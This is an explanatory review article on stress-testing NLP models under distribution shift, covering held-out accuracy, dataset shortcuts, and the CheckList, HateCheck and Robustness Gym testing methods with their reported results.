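# Stress testing language systems under distribution shift: CheckList, Robustness Gym, Dynabench and HELM compared

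## Why average accuracy can mislead when the inputs change

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds programs to read, classify and produce text. Researchers have long judged a program by a single number, the share of correct answers it gives on a benchmark, which is a public set of test examples with an agreed scoring rule. That number predicts well how the program will do on similar examples, but much less well when the inputs change, and users often write differently from the people whose text went into the benchmark. Stress testing is the deliberate search for inputs on which a system with a good average score performs poorly. Between 2020 and 2022, four research teams each proposed a different way to do this.

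Most of the early work concerns three tasks. In sentiment analysis, the program decides whether the opinion in a text, such as a product review, is positive, negative or neutral. In the simplest form of question answering, the program picks out the words in a passage that answer a given question. In natural language inference (NLI), the program decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) describe question answering and NLI as canonical tasks, and say that some people wrongly consider sentiment analysis solved.

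### The held-out test and its assumption

Developers usually split a dataset into three parts. They train the model on the training set, use the validation set to compare versions and choose settings, and leave the test set unused until the end. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on test examples that come from the same source as the training data.

Data are normally split into training and test sets at random. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers, observes that for decades researchers commonly required only that the two sets differ. Statisticians call the examples in such random splits independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same source by the same chance process, regardless of the others. Applying the test score to future users assumes that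 their inputs come from that source too. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) explains that the validation score estimates later performance when this assumption holds, but is too high when conditions change. Its example is a program that finds names in news articles, which becomes outdated as new people and companies enter the news.

Accuracy on a held-out test set can be a good guide to accuracy on new data collected the same way. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) is one of the better demonstrations of this, and it also shows the method's limits. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. By 2020 researchers had competed on the same SQuAD test set for almost four years, long enough that they might have fitted their models to it. To check, Miller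 and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the original procedure on fresh Wikipedia articles, then ran over 100 submitted models on it. They found little sign of the problem, as scores on the two sets differed by only 1.5 points on average on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures the overlap in words between the program's answer and the correct one.

Miller and colleagues then kept the procedure and changed the source of the passages. The models lost an average of 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon product reviews. Human readers (the researchers themselves, after some practice) lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points on the same three sets, so the new passages were not simply harder. Each extra point a model scored on SQuAD came with roughly one extra point on the new text. Held-out accuracy therefore ranked the models in about the right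 order but badly overstated how well they would do on product reviews.

### How inputs can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested a system and those it meets in use. The usual formal description starts from the joint probability of an input *x* and its correct answer *y*, which factors into two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) describes which answer is correct for a given input, and so describes the task. Either can change, and a change in p(x) alone is called covariate shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in real applications, distinguishes two forms of domain shift, both of which can occur while the task stays the same.

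One way inputs can change is in their mix of subgroups. A filter for toxic comments on a news site may have been trained on comments that mention Christians, Muslims, women or gay people in certain proportions. If the readership changes, those proportions change too, even though no type of comment is new. This matters because such filters tend to learn a false association between toxicity and the mere mention of some groups, so their accuracy varies from group to group.

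Inputs can also change when new kinds appear. One task in *WILDS* is to predict star ratings from product reviews, and none of the reviewers in the test set appear in the training set. The Reddit and Amazon passages were also a new kind of input for models that had learnt question answering from Wikipedia.

When p(y | x) changes, the same words call for a different answer. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and a compliment in a review of mascara. Meanings can also change over time. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, mentions a negative word that becomes slang for something good. Hupkes and colleagues call this kind of shift label shift, whereas *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists label shift separately and uses "concept shift" for a changed relation between input and answer. It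 is harder to test than the other kinds, because if the same example has one correct answer in training and another in the test, there is no way to say which answer a good model should give. A common solution is to add the missing context to the input, for example by stating that the review is about mascara, which removes the contradiction.

### The average as a weighted sum

Average accuracy *A* is a sum over subgroups, in which each group's accuracy *a* counts in proportion to its share *w* of the test set:

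A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Suppose a system answers 96% of common cases correctly and 40% of rare ones. On a test set with 95% common and 5% rare cases, its average accuracy is 0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 40 = 93.2%. If rare cases grow to 30% of what users send, the average falls to 0.70 × 96 + 0.30 × 40 = 79.2%. The model is unchanged. Accuracy drops by 14 points because the share of rare cases has risen by 25 percentage points, and the system is 56 points less accurate on them than on common cases.

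The formula also shows why developers may leave the gap alone. With the original mix, raising accuracy on common cases from 96% to 98% adds 1.9 points to the average. Raising it on rare cases from 40% to 60%, surely the larger improvement for the people affected, adds only 1.0. Koh and colleagues therefore judge models on several of their datasets by performance on the worst subgroup instead. As long as accuracy within each group holds steady, no change in the mix can push the average below the worst group's accuracy, which is 40% in the example.

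Reweighting the old group accuracies works only when the mix of groups is all that changes. The old test set has no examples of a new kind of input, so there is no measured accuracy to include in the sum. If the relation between input and answer changes, the accuracies within the groups change too, and reweighting the old ones no longer gives a reliable average.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

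A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in a dataset without being the reason it is right. The best-documented case comes from SNLI, a large natural language inference (NLI) dataset. To build it, researchers showed paid online workers a photo caption and asked them to write three hypotheses, one that must be true, one that might be true and one that cannot be true. A quick way to write the third is to add "not". For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she is not taking money for them.

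In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should do little better than guessing, and always choosing the most frequent label gives 34.3% accuracy. The classifier reached 67.0%. Words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" were associated with contradiction, long sentences with neutral, and generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" with entailment. The generic words may come from the annotators' instructions, which included an example that turned dogs in a field into animals outdoors. Gururangan and colleagues use the term "annotation artefacts" for these traces of how the hypotheses were written.

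They then split the test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. DIIN, a leading model of the time, scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Its overall score of 86.5% is again a weighted sum, with weights of about two thirds for the easy examples and one third for the hard ones. The gap between the two scores is only an approximate measure of shortcut use. Some easy examples involve genuine inference, such as from "dog" to "animal", and removing every contradiction that contains "no" would only make "no" a sign of the other two labels.

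A more direct test uses cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models judge a hypothesis to follow whenever all its words occur in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the premise is "The judge paid the actor". In the training set of MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI, they counted 2,158 examples that fit the rule and 261 that break it, so training did little to discourage the shortcut. Four models with high MultiNLI scores mostly got under 10% on cases where this rule or two narrower versions of it fail, although guessing would get 50%. BERT, then among the best models available, got none of the examples with subject and object swapped right. Adding similar examples to the training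 data reduced the problem, which suggests that the data were at least part of the cause.

The artefacts also appear in NLI data written by large language models. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers that see only the hypothesis do well on such data, and that classifiers trained on one model's data transfer better to another model's data than to SNLI. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody" and "no" among the strongest signs of contradiction.

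### Three separate faults

These problems need different fixes, though they are easily confused. Averaging itself hides differences between subgroups. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) note in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* that a minority may get low accuracy even when the average is high. Anyone with group labels for the test examples can detect this by scoring each group separately.

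Average accuracy rewards shortcuts because a correct answer earns full credit however the system reached it. Splitting the test set by topic or author will not expose a shortcut that works in every part. The tester needs examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, as in the example of the judge and the actor.

The remaining problem is the sample itself. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that held-out data are often not comprehensive and contain the same biases as the training data. SQuAD's test set contained no product reviews, so only new data, not any slice of that test set, could have revealed the 17-point loss on Amazon text. A model's reliance on shortcuts will also usually go undetected when the people who wrote the test set had the same habits as those who wrote the training set.

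### When nobody outside knows the training data

Everything so far depends on being able to compare the test inputs with the training data, which is simple for SNLI or SQuAD. Large language models learn in stages, starting with pretraining on a very broad collection of text, then fine-tuning on instructions with good responses, then further training on people's preferences. Outsiders often know little about any of these stages. In 2022, Liang and colleagues gave this as one reason for not measuring robustness to distribution shift directly. Hupkes and colleagues needed a category of "assumed shift" for studies that assume a difference between training and test data without checking it, in some cases because the training data were not public.

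Disclosure has since got worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what AI developers reveal, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque subjects. The project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, records poor scores on data in all three editions since 2023. The practical danger is that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that this can happen even without contamination, where the test examples themselves are in the training data.

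Even full disclosure of the training data would not give a single standard for what counts as shift. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining shift separately for each training stage, so that an input is unfamiliar to a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data. A programming request in an odd format may be familiar from pretraining but new to the instruction data. If the model then fails, it has failed to follow an instruction, and more knowledge would not have helped.

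Researchers have found two ways around the difficulty. One is to train a small model from scratch on known text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with machine-written children's stories that should contain no typing errors, so any typo in the test should be new to the model, though the result is only a toy model. The other is to measure shift relative to the fine-tuning data, since fine-tuning is the one training stage the researcher controls. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) took users' real requests to OpenAI models and fine-tuned pairs of smaller models from the same base. In each pair, one model was trained on requests like those in the test, and the other on requests from an earlier period, another user group or another region. On a similarity measure where values near 0 mean a large difference,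 requests from different periods averaged 0.54 and requests from different regions 0.05. The model with the mismatched data lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons on average, with another language model as judge. This figure doesn't measure how far accuracy fell, because a model can lose many comparisons by small margins. It does show that users differ enough for the choice of training requests to matter, even when both models share the same undisclosed or partly known pretraining.

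The four projects address the faults of average accuracy in different ways. CheckList, from Ribeiro and colleagues, replaces the single score with many small tests, each of one behaviour, such as handling negation, where a model's reliance on a shortcut is likely to show. Robustness Gym, from Goel and colleagues, is a software toolkit that scores models on subgroups hidden by the average, as well as on altered inputs, deliberate attacks and separate test sets. Dynabench, from Kiela and colleagues, is a web platform where people write new examples to fool a current model, which avoids the biases of a fixed dataset. HELM (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*), from Liang and colleagues, widens both the sample and the scoring by running 30 models through a common set of uses and measuring properties such as robustness and fairness alongside accuracy.

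## CheckList: testing one behaviour at a time

CheckList takes its central idea, black-box or behavioural testing, from software engineering. A tester feeds a program chosen inputs and compares the outputs with what the program should do, without looking at the code. Ribeiro and colleagues argue for testing language models the same way. A single accuracy figure gives little indication of where a model fails or how to repair it, and most earlier alternatives covered only one task, such as NLI, or one property, such as resistance to typos. Black-box tests also work on systems whose internals are undisclosed, so a tester can run the same cases on a research model and a commercial service.

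Software engineers often test a program one component at a time, but a modern language model has no separate component for negation or for names. CheckList therefore organises its tests by capability, meaning something a reader must be able to do with language to perform the task.

### The matrix

Testers fill in a grid with capabilities as rows and types of test as columns. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities. Three are about words: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, and the names of people and places. Four are about how words fit together: negation, the order of events, what a pronoun refers to, and who did what to whom. The other three are robustness to typos and irrelevant additions, fairness, and logical consistency. Testers should add any other capabilities that matter for their own task.

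A minimum functionality test is a set of short, simple examples, with known answers, that test one behaviour. It is similar to a unit test in software. For example, a sentiment model passes the case "This was a good flight" only if it labels the sentence positive.

An invariance test changes an existing input in a way that should not affect the answer. If a customer tweets that an airline should be the first to fly to Cuba, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" should not change the predicted sentiment.

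A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should change the answer, or at least should not push it the wrong way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. Sometimes the expected answer is a specific label. If two duplicate questions ask about the population of England and one is changed to ask about Turkey, the model should label them as not duplicates. These tests check equivariance, the requirement that an answer change correctly when the relevant meaning changes. The tweet test checks it only weakly, because a model also passes if its sentiment score stays the same.

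Most tests of these last two types only compare two outputs, so testers don't need the right answer to the original input and can use any unlabelled text, such as real tweets.

Sentiment models return a probability as well as a label, and the pass rule has a margin of 0.1 so that trivial changes in probability do not count. An invariance case fails only if the label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. A model passes if its probability of "positive" falls from 0.52 to 0.48, because the change is small, or from 0.95 to 0.60, because the label stays the same. It fails if the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.40. In the directional tests that add a phrase, a model fails if the probability moves by more than 0.1 in the wrong direction, whether or not the label changes. For example, it fails if its positive score falls from 0.95 to 0.80 after someone adds "You are brilliant".

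Here is part of the grid for Google's sentiment service, with the failure rate (the share of cases the system gets wrong) in each cell:

| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Names of people and places | 0.0% | 20.8% | not tested |
| Negation | 76.4% | not tested | not tested |

The middle row shows why one type of test is not enough. The service made no mistakes on the simple examples with names, yet swapping one place name for another in real tweets changed about a fifth of its answers.

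### From a template to a failure rate

The 76.4% for negation comes from a single sentence with gaps, "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}". The tester writes a list of words for each gap. Suppose the lists are "didn't" and "can't say I" for the negation, "love" and "like" for the positive verb, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the thing. The software generates every combination, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". The template makes all twelve negative, so nobody has to label them individually. If a model classifies nine of them as positive or neutral, its failure rate is 9/12, or 75%.

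Longer lists catch failures that a few handwritten sentences would miss, such as when a model handles "didn't" but not "can't say I", but they take some imagination to write. CheckList helps by suggesting words using a masked language model, which is trained to fill gaps in text. Given "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa returns words such as "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester sorts these into positive, negative and neutral lists, which can be reused in other tests. Some gaps need no sorting, because any noun that fits "This is a good ___" will do. CheckList can also combine the suggestions with WordNet, a database of relations between words, to keep only the synonyms that suit the sentence.

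### What the tests found

In November 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and they got similar results when they repeated the tests the following April. They also tested BERT and its successor RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. The two models scored 92.7% and 94.8% respectively on SST-2. The tests used the language of airline customers on Twitter. The table gives some of the failure rates as percentages.

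| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain opinion: "I despised that aircraft" | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Random link or user name added to a tweet | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Changed opinion: "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Negated criticism: "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
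| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negated praise with filler: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| No opinion: "That is a private aircraft" | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |

The published tests were chosen for their high failure rates, so these figures don't measure the services' overall quality. Some of the failures are still hard to excuse. Google's service misclassified more than half of the sentences like "The food is not poor", and Amazon's misclassified 29.4%. Apart from the tests that call for a neutral answer, the two research models did better than the commercial services on almost everything. This is surprising, since the research models were trained on film reviews, while the companies advertised their services for social media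 and kept improving them with customer feedback.

The best argument for the method comes from comparing these results with the benchmark. About 18% of the sentences in SST-2's validation set contain a negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%. The simple tests exposed failures in both models that a developer would have missed even by scoring those sentences separately, presumably because a sentence from a real review often contains other clues to the writer's opinion, and the template removes them. The contrast is much sharper for BERT than for RoBERTa, which failed only 2.6% of the "not poor" cases. RoBERTa's highest failure rate on negation, 95.4%, came from sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", where the expected answer was "neutral", a label the model had not been trained to use.

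Other tasks produced similar failures. On Quora Question Pairs, where a model decides whether two questions have the same meaning, both models scored above 91%, higher than people do. Yet RoBERTa failed 96.8% of the cases that contrast being an adviser with having been one. A larger BERT model with an F1 score of 93.2 on SQuAD got every case wrong when the question contained a negation, such as "Who is not an actor?"

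The question-answering templates also exposed a gender stereotype. Given a text such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was, the model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the names were swapped, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the pattern reversed.

### Whether other people can use it

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two user studies. In one, they spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service in the table. The team already used public benchmarks and its own test sets, including one for negation, and had fixed many bugs reported by customers. It came up with about 30 tests, and there was time to implement about 20. Some were new to the researchers, such as tests of hashtags like "#IHateYou" and indirect complaints like "I wish it was good". The team found many unknown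 bugs and said it would adopt the method. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of those bugs five hours of ordinary testing would have found. The researchers also helped implement the tests, and Ribeiro worked at Microsoft.

The other study was a controlled experiment. Eighteen people with some training in NLP had two hours to test BERT on question pairs, using only minimum functionality tests. Six worked unaided, six received the list of capabilities, and six received both the list and the template tools. The unaided group wrote an average of 5.8 tests each and found 2.2 serious bugs, meaning those they rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity. The group with both the list and the template tools wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 serious bugs. A user who had written no tests rated the bugs again, and the overall result was almost the same.

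The group with only the list found 5.5 serious bugs, so most of the gain came from a page of suggestions about what to test, without any software. The templates mainly raised the number of cases per test, from 5 to 198. With six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 bugs could easily be chance.

### How much a pass or a failure proves

Passing a test is weak evidence that a model behaves well. All three commercial services correctly rated "I am a black woman" and similar sentences about other groups as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues note that this shows only that the services are not unfair enough to fail such a simple test. BERT did fail it, always answering "negative" when the sentence mentioned a black, atheist, gay or lesbian person. Passing an invariance test is especially weak evidence, because a model that gives the same answer to every input passes all of them.

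Templates are also narrow. The published sentiment tests swap the names of people and places, but Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, point out that they never swap the names of organisations, which should matter just as little. And 198 sentences from one template are far less varied than 198 sentences by different people, so a company can't use a 76.4% failure rate on that template to estimate how many of its customers' negations its service will misread. Defenders reply that invariance and directional tests can run on real text, which answers the complaint about artificial sentences. They also reply that anyone can add a missing test, but someone has to think of it first.

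Some of the expected answers are also open to dispute. SST-2 has only two labels, positive and negative, so BERT and RoBERTa could not answer "neutral". Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if the probability of "positive" lay between one third and two thirds. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that a BERT model trained on the same data had an average confidence of 0.97, so its scores seldom fell in that range. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge the cause and leave these tests out when they compare the research models with the commercial ones. Someone who needs a neutral label would still be right to reject both models, but the failure doesn't show whether they can handle the sentence.

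The same high confidence undermines some of the directional tests. One of them adds "I used to think" to a statement and requires that the model not become more confident. A model that is already almost certain can hardly fail this test. Luz de Araujo and Roth also object that these tests treat confidence as a measure of sentiment strength, when low confidence may only mean that a sentence is hard or ambiguous.

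The released tests also contained at least one clear mistake, which Luz de Araujo and Roth noticed and corrected. Pairs such as "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" were labelled as duplicates. The error may explain an odd result in the original paper. RoBERTa failed every case of this test and every case of its counterpart, where swapping the names makes no difference ("Is Nicole related to Heather?"). A model that treated all swapped pairs as different would fail every case of both tests if the first test's labels were wrong.

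### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), the best-known descendant of CheckList, tests programs that detect hate speech. Its researchers took more care than CheckList's over which behaviours to test and whether the expected answers were right. They listed 59 behaviours after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. They kept 29, dropping those on which there was no broad agreement, such as humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Five trained annotators then checked each case. The researchers removed any case on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with all cases from the same templates, which left 3,728 cases.

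Eighteen of the tests contain hate in different forms. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", or counter speech, in which someone quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT models trained on different sets of tweets, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and a commercial product called SiftNinja. Perspective was over 95% accurate on 11 of the 18 hateful tests, but it got only 3.8% of the negated cases right, and the BERT models got about 12%. Perspective was also right on only 15.6% of the counter speech that quotes hate, so a platform that relied on such a filter would delete the posts of people who object to abuse.

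SiftNinja got 96.2% of the negated cases right, but only because it labelled nearly everything harmless. It recognised just 9.0% of the hateful cases. Pairing each kind of hate with a harmless look-alike exposes this problem and is a good remedy for the weakness of single tests. Röttger and colleagues describe their tests as having "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal a weakness, but a good score does not establish a general strength. They recommend using the tests alongside held-out data, not in its place. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten languages.

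### Training on the tests

When a test reveals a weakness, developers can train the model on similar examples, but it may learn only to pass the test and not the behaviour itself. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) examined this in *Checking HateCheck* by fine-tuning BERT on part of HateCheck, each time holding out one behaviour, one target group, or a whole class of related behaviours, such as all those involving negation. Accuracy rose on the held-out behaviours. It rose more on the held-out groups, as expected, since the same templates are used for every group with only one word changed. On held-out classes it fell slightly, by an amount that could be chance. On ordinary tweets the models got significantly worse. In the most extreme case, the probability that a model gave to the correct label of a hateful tweet fell from 98.44% to 0.06%.

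The 2023 study repeated the exercise with CheckList's own tests for sentiment, question pairs and question answering. To prevent a model from looking good by sacrificing one kind of performance for another, Luz de Araujo and Roth combined its ordinary benchmark score *a* with its average pass rate *s* in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

G = 2as / (a + s)

The table shows G, in per cent, for models trained first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and tests.

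| Task | No training on tests | Behaviours seen in training | Unseen behaviours, related ones seen | Unseen classes of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 73 | 94 | 90 | 80 |
| Question pairs | 75 | 94 | 79 | 76 |
| Question answering | 68 | 90 | 68 | 64 |

All three tasks show large gains on the behaviours seen in training. Much of the gain carries over to unseen behaviours for sentiment, but little does for question pairs and none for question answering. A developer who tested only the seen behaviours would miss this difference.

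When the final stage of training included no ordinary data, models could perform very badly on such data. The question-answering model's share of exactly correct answers on SQuAD fell from 84.6% to 3.8%, even though its scores on the minimum functionality tests were nearly perfect. A sentiment model trained in this stage only on invariance and directional tests labelled 95% of film-review sentences negative, when the true share was 47%. The model had learned a shortcut, as can happen with other datasets, because a constant answer satisfies most such tests. Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests for the time being. A developer who does so anyway should keep entire classes of behaviour out of the training data for the final check.

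With newer models, a developer can describe the desired behaviour in the prompt without changing the model's weights. *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) examines this approach with the same design. It includes some specifications in the prompt and omits others to test how the model performs on behaviours the prompt doesn't mention.

### Use on large language models

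Newer models still have some of the weaknesses found in older ones. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran HateCheck on three language models without training them for the task. Llama-3 got 37% of the negated cases wrong, compared with about 87% for BERT. But on counter speech that quotes hate, it was wrong 94% of the time, compared with 73% and 67% for the two BERT models. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) wrote similar tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese for *SEAHateCheck*. OpenAI's o3 did best, with F1 scores (here a balance between missed hate and false alarms) of 80 to 89. Counter speech was again the weakest point across the models, and negated hate also remained difficult.

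General-purpose versions of CheckList have had more problems with their expected answers. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) altered 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions and gave them to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded. When the questions came with background information, the models answered at least 92% of the originals correctly but passed only 64% to 84% of the negation tests. The printed rule for these tests is that the answer should be reversed, but one example changes "common" to "not uncommon" in a question about finding penguins in Miami, which leaves the right answer unchanged. If the scoring followed the printed rule, some of the answers marked as failures were correct.

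Racharak and colleagues also report possible gender bias, because the label for "The traffic is heavy" changed from negative to neutral when the sentence became "She thinks the traffic is heavy". But the new sentence also reports someone's opinion, which could explain the different label. Separating the two explanations would require a matching sentence with "he".

The largest study of this kind, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), measured how often such false alarms occur. It collected 191 published rules about how outputs should relate when inputs change, and applied 36 of them to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 in about 560,000 tests. On average, 18% of the tests failed. The researchers examined more than 900 of the failures by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was changing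 the input too much or too little. For example, one "typo" turned "the capital of Chile" into "the apitpul of Chile". In other cases, the program that compared the answers did not recognise that two differently worded replies meant the same thing.

Cho and colleagues also compared their tests with ordinary labelled answers. In about 11% of cases the model's original answer was right but the test failed, so this kind of testing can find problems that held-out accuracy misses. In about 27% the original answer was wrong but the test passed, usually because the model was wrong in the same way both times. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software behind the study, reports that the share of false alarms ranges from 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and the task. A failure rate from automatic tests therefore means little until someone has checked a sample of the failures for that rule.

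A pass rule is even harder to define for long free-text answers, since no single label is correct. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) cites CheckList as a forerunner and proposes using several kinds of check together, including fixed rules, reference answers and human judgement. It allows grading by another language model only as one of these checks, because such graders have their own biases, for instance towards longer answers.

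*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the expected behaviour from the safety claims that companies publish about their models. Its framework, LEST, selects the claims that an outsider can test by sending prompts, links each one to suitable test prompts and variations of them, and specifies for each claim whether a refusal is the right response. Many published claims may not be testable from outside. When a claim is testable, a failure counts against the company's own description of its product, so the expected answer is much harder to dispute.

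## Robustness Gym: scoring subgroups and altered inputs

CheckList gives a developer one way to make tests. To find out how the same model performs on very short messages, or whether a spammer could defeat it, the developer needs other programs, each with its own data format and way of presenting results. Goel and colleagues call this lock-in, because a person who has adopted one tool can easily run only the tests it supports. For example, TextAttack searches for small changes to a text that make a model fail, while CheckList users can fill in templates but cannot run such a search. Robustness Gym, released in January 2021, combines these kinds of test in one program.

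Goel and colleagues also argue that developers should keep evaluating a model after release, adding tests as use reveals new weaknesses. Old tests remain useful because an update that fixes one problem can bring back another. Continued testing requires records, but few people published them in 2020. That September, Goel and colleagues checked all 3,301 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 65% had a model card, the page meant to describe a model, but only 6% had a card with any information about evaluation. The researchers blame the lack of good reporting tools. Many of the uploads may also have been experiments that nobody expected others to use.

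### Four kinds of test

The examples in the table are for sentiment analysis of film reviews.

| Kind of test | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation | Selects existing examples that share a property | Reviews of fewer than 50 words |
| Transformation | Alters examples by a fixed rule | Replace words with synonyms |
| Adversarial attack | Looks for alterations that make this model fail | Add "aaaabbbb" to the end of a review |
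| Evaluation set | Uses another dataset or writes new examples | Reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist |

Subpopulations take the least work, because the tester already has the model's output for every example and only has to sort the outputs into groups. But a subpopulation can only contain examples from the original test set.

Transformations and attacks both alter the text. A transformation applies the same rule whichever model is being tested, so the drop in accuracy suggests how well the model would perform if users' text changed in that way. An attack usually tries one alteration after another until the model fails, which shows what a determined opponent could do. That matters for a spam filter, but attacks reveal little about ordinary use and take far more computing than transformations.

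Evaluation sets tend to need the most human work. Goel and colleagues classify CheckList as an evaluation set, although its invariance tests fit their definition of a transformation. They classify Dynabench as an attack because people using it write examples to defeat a live model.

### From a dataset to a report

Suppose a developer suspects that an NLI model relies on whether the premise and hypothesis are about the same length. To check, the developer needs the number of words in each. A standard language-processing program such as spaCy can count them. Robustness Gym stores such output alongside each example, so slow steps, such as parsing the grammar of every sentence, need to run only once, however many tests use the result.

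The developer next writes or chooses a slice builder, a piece of code that selects or alters examples to produce a set for scoring. Here it could be a short function that keeps the 10% of pairs with the largest difference in length. A built-in slice builder can pick out hypotheses that contain "her" or "she". Developers can also combine builders, for instance by replacing words with synonyms in the pairs that differ most in length.

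A test bench holds the finished sets and has a version number. It records where each set came from and which steps produced it, so a colleague can rebuild a test without the original code. The software scores a model on the test bench and produces a report with one row per set. Each row gives the accuracy, the number of examples, and how often each answer occurs among the correct labels and among the model's predictions. In Goel and colleagues' report on a BERT model trained on SNLI, accuracy was 90.9% on the original examples and 65.8% after the software added keyboard typos. A third of the altered pairs were contradictions, but the model labelled 44% of the altered pairs as contradictions, so a developer would know to look into why it predicts that label too often.

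Goel and colleagues describe testing as a loop of contemplating, creating and consolidating, which means choosing the next test, building it, and saving the results for others to use. They advise developers to choose tests according to their aim (coping with new inputs, finding bias or resisting attack) and their resources. They suggest that developers without much computing power begin with subpopulations, and that testing start with easy, broad tests, such as long against short inputs, and move on to narrow ones, such as questions about the Beatles. This advice is sensible but general, and someone still has to think of the groups unless a program searches for weak ones. Goel and colleagues left the advice out of the shorter version they published in June 2021.

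### Three hours with a Salesforce team

Goel and colleagues tried out the loop on a sentiment service that Salesforce sells. During a three-hour video call with one member of the service's team, one of the researchers shared a screen and ran all the tests. The researchers could send examples to the model but not see inside it, and they did all their own computing on a laptop.

The team was mainly worried about bias, so the session began with examples containing any of nine identity words. The model did no worse on these than on average, but it did up to 18% worse on some topics. Typing errors and paraphrases lowered performance by 6%, and performance was 5% lower on a public sentiment dataset from outside the company. The team tested the model on 172 subpopulations, four transformations and one outside dataset, and reported that performance "degraded significantly" on 12 of the subpopulations.

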